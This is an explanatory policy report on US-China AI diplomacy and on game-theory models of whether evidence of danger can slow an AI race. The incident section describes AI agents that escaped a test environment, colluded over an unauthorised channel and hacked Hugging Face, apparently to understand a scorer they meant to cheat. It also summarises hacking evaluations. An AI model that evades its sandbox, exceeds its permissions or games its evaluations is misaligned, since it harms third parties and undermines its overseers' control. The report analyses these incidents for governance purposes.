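# Persuading Other Governments to Restrain Advanced AI by Sharing Evidence of Danger

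## The proposal, and where talks between governments stand

Some researchers and policy groups argue that a government which believes advanced AI is dangerous should show its evidence to rival governments, so that they all slow down together. The argument is part of AI governance, the field that studies how states and companies can steer the technology. Supporters often cite the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The United States and China are the main case because they lead in AI, and either may try to persuade the other.

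Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these systems work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, sometimes in large groups. One worry is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, for example to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. The difference matters in diplomacy because a government that sees proof that a model can break into foreign networks may want that model for its own hackers, but no government gains from a model that ignores its operators.

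Both dangers grow with capability, and capability is growing faster partly because AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### The proposal

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that a huge way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing ...". She was referring to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Her remark appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plan for talks with China that September by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Under the plan, American officials would open with a technical briefing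 on the attack, take questions from the Chinese officials, and then ask directly whether China would help develop ways of pacing AI.

The think tank appealed to each side's self-interest and did not ask either to trust the other. It assumed that the Chinese Communist Party fears any disorder that could threaten its rule, and that Chinese leaders think a runaway model is more likely to come from an American company rushing under pressure from competitors and investors than from a Chinese one. These assumptions are conjecture, supported mainly by a speech in which Xi Jinping, China's president, asked that AI remain "always under human control".

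Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and leader of the American side in the talks, put the opposing view on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Chinese policy is settled, briefing China's leaders would give away information and achieve nothing. But if the policy depends on what those leaders know about the danger and expect of Washington, Bessent's reason for refusing to pause is also a reason to brief them. The Center for American Progress acknowledged both possibilities and hoped for the second.

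Employees of leading AI companies put pacing on the political agenda in July 2026, when they asked the US government in an open letter to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By September more than 1,300 had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, although it did not define how pacing would work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), then gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets that nobody asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far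 as they can verify compliance. Under this proposal, training would continue throughout. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, outlined legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI, and praised the new US-China hotline. It also backed American export controls, which are among Beijing's chief grievances.

### What governments could agree to

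In a mild version of the proposal, two governments would only exchange findings about dangerous behaviour, testing methods, and research on keeping models under control. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest control research. It argues that a country that keeps a good safety technique secret makes others more likely to build an uncontrollable model, which would harm that country along with everyone else.

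Governments can also promise to warn each other of serious incidents, which requires agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how quickly. A more demanding option is joint testing, in which both countries run the same evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do) and compare results. The idea has some support on both sides. The Center for American Progress cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, reports that American specialists in unofficial talks have suggested starting with biosecurity assessments, the permissions that developers give to agents, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The article's writer took part in some of those talks.

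All of these arrangements still let developers go as fast as they can. A restraint agreement would commit governments to slowing, capping or halting the growth of AI capabilities. Under a pacing agreement, developers might have to complete certain safety checks before they train or release each stronger model. A cap would set a ceiling, for instance on the compute (computing power) used to train one model. A halt would stop the training of more capable systems for a fixed period or until the parties agreed to resume. Private groups have already drafted treaties that go this far. The more one side gives up, the more the other gains by cheating, so restraint agreements need much more verification (ways for one party to check that another is complying) than an exchange of research papers does.

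Supporters of modest agreements often hope to build on them. The Center for American Progress, for example, suggested that the two governments start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI and widen it over time.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans spoke mostly about misuse, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Geopolitechs, some on the American side complained afterwards that Beijing had sent diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks never seriously addressed the risks of frontier systems. The meeting ended without a joint commitment. A few months later, the United States gathered a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

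Talks on a narrower subject made more progress. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Lima statement covers only this use of AI, so both countries could honour it while training ever stronger models. The two presidents also included no way to check compliance.

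Official contact on AI safety then lapsed. For most of its first year, the second Trump administration negotiated with Beijing about chips and computing power instead. Scientists, think tanks and companies continued unofficial dialogue, but the two sides had very different ideas of "AI safety". Chinese participants tended to raise chip restrictions, content rules, model registration and copyright in training data, while Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and agents that deceive their operators. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should be leading the conversation.

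The newsletter Geopolitechs tentatively credits Claude Mythos Preview with reviving official talks. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because it was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met. If the newsletter is right, evidence of danger moved the US government, whose own industry had built the model. This supports the proposal less strongly than a change of mind in Beijing would have.

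The U.S. and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and North Korea but does not mention AI.

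Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed the subject in New York on 20 September. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions this in one sentence, at the end of an account of trade talks. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that at the meeting Bessent proposed a system by which each government would alert the other to AI incidents, and that the proposal did not cover chip export controls.

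After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published matching statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council promised it "in" November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

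An agreement to exchange views obliges officials to meet but doesn't require any developer to change its plans, and the White House wanted to keep it that way. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, said the United States and China face the same difficulty because each wants to avoid a catastrophe but also prizes AI as a means of competing with the other.

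In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would go beyond exchanging views. But this was an American agenda, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these topics.

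Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting, their third of the year, was notably warm, with a hug at the airport. On AI, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

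The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had nonetheless reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording could leave smaller operations to machines. Both wordings go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Yet by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries were also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent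 in data centres abroad.

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its November exchange as a separate session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and two days before it the governments had announced no other date. The presidents plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with decisions pending on tariff cuts and on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. As of 6 December 2026, no agreement between the two governments limits the growth of AI capabilities.

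### The incident channel

The alert channel is the most concrete product of the talks so far and the closest to Toner's idea, since a warning is itself evidence of danger. The governments have published very little about how it will operate. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found the same gaps and added that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what either government should do once an alert arrives.

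A case from June 2026 illustrates the trouble with an undefined threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably call this a minor intrusion in a third country and not disclose it, while a Chinese official could just as reasonably call it a model acting outside its developer's control inside a government's computers and want to hear about it at once. Stan reported that Bessent's original proposal concerned incidents that amount to national security threats. That limits which incidents qualify, but each government would still decide what counts as such a threat.

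Before the September talks, Chinese state television had asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", which the Center for American Progress considered a workable starting point for a shared definition. Agreement on the words would help, but Beijing could still mistake an American company's accident for an operation by the American state. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side may misread a technical failure as an attack. LaRoche drew a comparison with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The record between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging, and even the Center for American Progress, which wanted an "AI red phone", conceded that earlier hotlines between the two had a mixed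 history.

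## Working out whether evidence would change a rival's choice

A briefing or an incident alert can slow a rival's AI programme only if believing in the danger would change the rival's choice. A government may accept that AI is dangerous and still race, because it expects to gain more than it risks or because it is sure that others will race. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps tell these cases apart.

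### A two-government example

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, and neither can see the other's decision in advance. If both restrain, each gets 50, in arbitrary units of national benefit. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 40, because both spend heavily and neither ends up far ahead.

Racing can also end in a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, which leaves both governments with −200 instead of these payoffs. The probability of catastrophe is p if one government races and 1.5p if both do. A government that races alone can therefore expect 100(1 − p) − 200p on average, or 100 − 300p. The same arithmetic gives its average payoff in the other cases:

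| This government's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 50 | −200p |
| Race | 100 − 300p | 40 − 360p |

Racing is the better choice against a rival that restrains itself when 100 − 300p is more than 50, which means p is below 1/6. Against a rival that races, racing is the better choice when 40 − 360p is more than −200p, which means p is below 1/4.

When p is below 1/6, then, racing is the dominant strategy, because each government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint, worth 50 to each, to a mutual race, worth 40 at most. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence of danger may not change what either government does. A government that raises its estimate of p from 1% to 10% has much more to worry about but still does better by racing.

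When p is between 1/6 and 1/4, the governments face an assurance problem, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. When p is above 1/4, restraint is the dominant strategy, so a government that believed p was that high would stop even if its rival kept racing.

In an assurance problem, a government's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. At p = 0.2, restraint yields 50 if the rival also restrains itself and −40 if the rival races, while racing yields 40 and −32 in the same two cases. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is better if 50q − 40(1 − q) is more than 40q − 32(1 − q), which simplifies to q above 4/9, or about 44%. Stronger evidence lowers the trust required. At p = 0.18 a government needs to be 74% confident in its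 rival's restraint, and at p = 0.22 only 23%.

A government's own belief in the danger is therefore not enough. Suppose both governments privately put p at 0.2. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other agrees, and an 80% chance that a government that agrees will restrain itself. A government that disagrees will race. Each then expects restraint with probability 0.4, just below the 4/9 needed, so both race even though they believe in the danger and would rather stop. Evidence about the other government's beliefs would help more than further evidence about AI. If Beijing learned of an American accident by spying, it might grow more worried, but Washington would not know that and would have no new reason to expect restraint. An open briefing lets each side see that the other has seen the evidence.

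Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reached a similar view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks of acceleration exceed the advantage of arriving first, though the countries may still race. They concluded that the incentives will favour acceleration until governments build ways to coordinate on "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each government knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But they assumed that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, so their model shows why shared belief would matter but doesn't address whether one government can persuade another to share its belief.

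The example also clarifies Bessent's argument that the United States cannot pause because China won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would keep going whatever China did. If it would pause alongside China, it faces an assurance problem, where persuasion has the best chance of working.

### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 1.5p is a guess, and much depends on it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analysed a game in which each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings that player a benefit of 1 and inflicts expected damage of r on each player. If the damage adds up, so that two processes cause 2r, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4. At r = 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does.

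Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so that a second one adds no risk. At r = 3/2 the players now face an assurance problem. He compares them to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, but if one lights candles every evening, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation and suggests that habit explains it, since people who have always lit small, safe candles may still expect candles to be lit when only large ones are for sale. He thinks the truth about AI probably lies between the two extremes.

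If a second racer adds no risk in the two-government example, the threshold of 1/6 stays the same, but the threshold of 1/4 disappears. A government that expects its rival to race will race too, however strong the evidence. The effect of evidence therefore depends on what it shows about the source of the danger. If the source is a training method that every developer uses, the situation is like Conitzer's flammable house, and evidence works only if it persuades both governments. But if the source is accidents at particular laboratories, each additional racer adds risk, and a frightened government has some reason to stop even if its rival doesn't.

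Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built the most pessimistic model of whether evidence of danger would change a rival's choice. He studied a race already under way in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. A player deciding whether to wait faces the catastrophe either way, so making it worse does not slow anyone down. It only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a system that they expect to do more harm than good. Tan predicts that even "warning shots", meaning disasters that humanity survives, will not deter the racers. He contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, which describes countries that have yet to decide whether to race.

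Tan's result holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless, which is what sharing evidence is meant to change. Still, officials who believed they were in the last months of a race might well reason as he describes. His remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's gains, which would change the payoffs rather than anyone's beliefs.

The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for how probable catastrophe must be for mutual restraint to become stable. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured from mutual restraint, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). In the two-government example, winning is worth 50 more than mutual restraint and catastrophe 250 less, so k is 5 and the threshold is 1/6. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe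 is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A government that already accepts a small chance of an accident may therefore change course if it learns that the accident could be irreversible.

Fear of defeat does not affect this threshold, because a government that restrains itself alongside its rival is not defeated. But the more a government fears defeat, the surer it must be of its rival's restraint before restraining itself. Suppose it thinks that being left behind would be as bad as the catastrophe, at −200 instead of 0. At p = 0.2, it must then be 94% sure that its rival will show restraint, up from 44%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI hardware, uses a model that treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but concedes that states would probably rather be conquered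 by humans than destroyed by AI. The paper adds that this preference could make racing somewhat more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low, because losing the race would be less terrible.

A government may also think the danger falls mainly on others. If it expects to lose only 20 in a catastrophe, racing remains dominant until p reaches 5/12, or about 42%. Telling this government that catastrophe is likelier than it thought probably wouldn't change its choice. Evidence that the harm would reach its own territory might work better.

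Racing is even harder to prevent when a government believes that its own developers are safe and only its rival's are careless. Such a government sees no added risk in its own racing, so it races at any value of p short of certain catastrophe. The proposed American briefing on the Hugging Face attack could backfire by convincing Beijing that American companies are reckless without shaking its confidence in Chinese companies.

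The table below collects these results. Each row changes one assumption of the original example and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Mutual restraint becomes stable above | A government restrains itself even if its rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | p = 17% | p = 25% |
| A second racer adds no risk | 17% | never |
| Catastrophe costs 2,000 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Defeat is as bad as catastrophe | 17% | 67% |
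| Catastrophe costs this government only 20 | 42% | 57% |

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do little good or even raise the overall risk, because competitors respond by deploying them. In the two-government example, the governments can sustain mutual restraint at p = 0.2, with no risk of catastrophe. If a new control technique cuts p to 0.15, racing becomes the dominant strategy, both governments race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 22.5%. The Center for American Progress's proposal to exchange safety research without an agreement to restrain development carries this risk, although the research would reduce the danger if the countries were going to race anyway.

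### Information about who is ahead

Evidence of danger often reveals how capable a model is, and that information has its own effect on a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, concludes that the danger grows as teams know more about capabilities.

In the model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

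For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, differences in capability can matter more than cutting corners. The formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows either capability, one-third if each knows only its own, and five-twelfths if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. But when capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability counts for little.

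The model depends on the unrealistic assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it by adding a variable for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. They found that when capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, so in less decisive races, public knowledge makes disaster less likely than private knowledge does.

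Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles but did not back up the claim. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented this race. But revealing a capability can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite project he had not treated as urgent. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were picked as illustrations and cannot show how often disclosure calms a race.

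How decisive a race is can also change as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it began to put speed before safety. AI may be following the same path. If recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, the AI race is becoming more decisive, and revealing that two countries are close in the race is becoming more dangerous.

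None of this shows that evidence of danger raises the risk, because the players in both models already know how likely a disaster is at a given level of safety and lack information only about capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a more relevant result. When states on average consider a disaster to be worse, the race becomes safer or stays as it was, whatever they know about capabilities. A state that cares about disaster also chooses more safety when its rival shares its concern than when its rival cares little. By this logic, a government that persuades its rival to take the danger seriously can be more careful itself.

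### Whether a lead or parity favours agreement

The two governments in the example are equals, but the United States has a large lead in compute over China. Suppose mutual restraint would freeze the lead, giving 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower, and a mutual race would give them 70 and 10. With the other payoffs unchanged, the leader will join in mutual restraint once p exceeds 2/15, or about 13%, and the follower once p exceeds 20%.

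Between these figures, evidence would persuade the leader to hold back but not the follower. At p = 0.18 the follower gets 40 from mutual restraint but can expect 46 by racing while the leader holds back. The leader could close this gap by transferring 7 units of its gains to the follower, perhaps as access to chips or technology. The follower would then get 47 and the leader 53, and neither could do better by racing alone.

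*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same asymmetry in a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and a lead in capability reliably brings victory, the formulas imply that two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once they consider catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Each would pause alone only if that ratio were about 8.9. If one state instead leads, with an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it will pause alongside a paused follower even if catastrophe would do it no additional harm, but the follower won't pause until the ratio reaches about 3.6.

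Roussel and colleagues describe near-parity as the point at which the temptation to cut corners is greatest. That is true for the leader, which has little reason to take risks when its lead is comfortable. But an agreement needs both states, and when the gap is wide the follower is the reluctant one. So although a lead makes it easier for one country to slow down by itself, two countries can keep a bargain more easily at parity. Stafford and colleagues found that the follower's choice also depends on its capability and hostility. A follower that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids risky technology unless it catches up, whereas a capable and very hostile one gambles to catch up. If that follower does catch up, the shared risk falls.

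In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei argued for an American lead over China in AI. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, it would make sense for both to keep going, "absent very strong evidence of danger". He wanted export controls on chips to widen the American lead. With a two-year lead, for example, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still finish first. He admitted that this might be futile.

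Amodei said that a truly convincing demonstration of danger to human civilisation might "change the game", but that the arguments available then were far too weak to make two superpowers pause. He told those who wanted a pause that their "number one task" should be to develop the evidence. In the two-government example, this means he thought both countries put p below 1/6. His 2026 essays put more weight on coordination between governments.

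In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) rejected the idea that equal rivals must race, arguing that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks both war between great powers and losing control of the AI. On this view, a rational state should prefer mutual restraint, and the obstacle is mistrust.

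Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) made a related case in *Against racing to AGI*. They began with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because it could cause catastrophes, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal or copy the racer's models or sabotage its data centres before it achieved lasting dominance. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race against one that is racing. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

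They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they concluded that a race between states had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. That conclusion is harder to defend now that Trump speaks of AI as a contest to be won. If both governments already think they are racing, the case for restraint depends on changing what each expects of the other.

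The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critique of American policy, argued that trying to hold China back with export controls blocks cooperation on safety and could even provoke a conflict over Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. This seems too pessimistic about dialogue, since Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 to discuss AI while the chip dispute continued. But a restraint agreement would require more of China than dialogue does. If Washington shows Beijing evidence of danger and tightens chip controls in the same month, Chinese leaders may accept the evidence and still suspect that the Americans want to freeze the race while they are ahead.

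## Choosing which evidence of danger to show

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, and a government that learns of a powerful system may want one. In the two-government example, suppose a government puts p at 0.15, so it expects 55 from racing against a rival that holds back and 50 from mutual restraint. If a briefing raises its estimate of p to 0.25, racing alone is worth only 25, and mutual restraint becomes the better choice. But if the government also concludes from the briefing that a successful solo race is worth 150 instead of 100, racing alone is worth 62.5, and the government is keener to race than before even though it sees more danger.

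Evidence of hacking skill probably both raises p and makes the prize more attractive, whereas evidence of lost control only raises p. The choice of evidence depends mainly on this difference, though most of the available evidence shows some hacking skill and some loss of control.

### Real incidents

The best-documented loss of control so far is the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack either company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own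 code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, then spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

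Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already found a way to cheat but believed an automated scorer would catch them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the break-in did not help the agents. The incident is unusually good evidence of lost control because it's hard to name anyone who gained from it.

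According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident*, the investigators and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August, and both reports also came out in Chinese. Anyone preparing a briefing should work from the reports themselves rather than summaries. For instance, ChinaTalk writes in its summary that none of the agents considered the attack unethical, but OpenAI published excerpts in which some agents called it unethical and refused to take part.

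The investigation also left large gaps. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own agents had taken part in the attack, to get through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

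One objection a sceptical official can raise is that OpenAI was advertising. Hendrix (2026) put this to Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, and Nguyen replied that no laboratory would want such an incident. His reply is somewhat persuasive, since OpenAI also had to admit that its agents had read hundreds of secrets stored in its own systems.

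A better answer is that OpenAI was careless and the fix is known. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating without permission, but nobody understood what it meant. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. An official in Beijing could conclude that Chinese companies need only keep their safeguards on.

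Evidence from other developers makes that conclusion harder to defend. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both acknowledged that their models hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models for the British government, also disclosed in *Updates on AISI's work* that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

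Accidents at several organisations suggest that the danger comes from methods that developers share, as in Conitzer's flammable house, rather than from one company's carelessness. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, so a comparable accident with a Chinese model would probably do more to persuade Beijing than ten more with American models.

### Tests of what a model can do

Governments can test what a model is capable of before it causes an accident. Soon after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own figures on the model's hacking skill in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network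 that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network was an easy target. The testers gave Mythos access to it and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

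Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos was unique, but it makes the general danger look greater, because a second company had reached the same level within about a month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's explanation that hacking skill increasingly arises as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a government can't count on models becoming more capable without also becoming better at hacking.

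By December there was much less doubt that AI models could break into well-defended networks. The institute had built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

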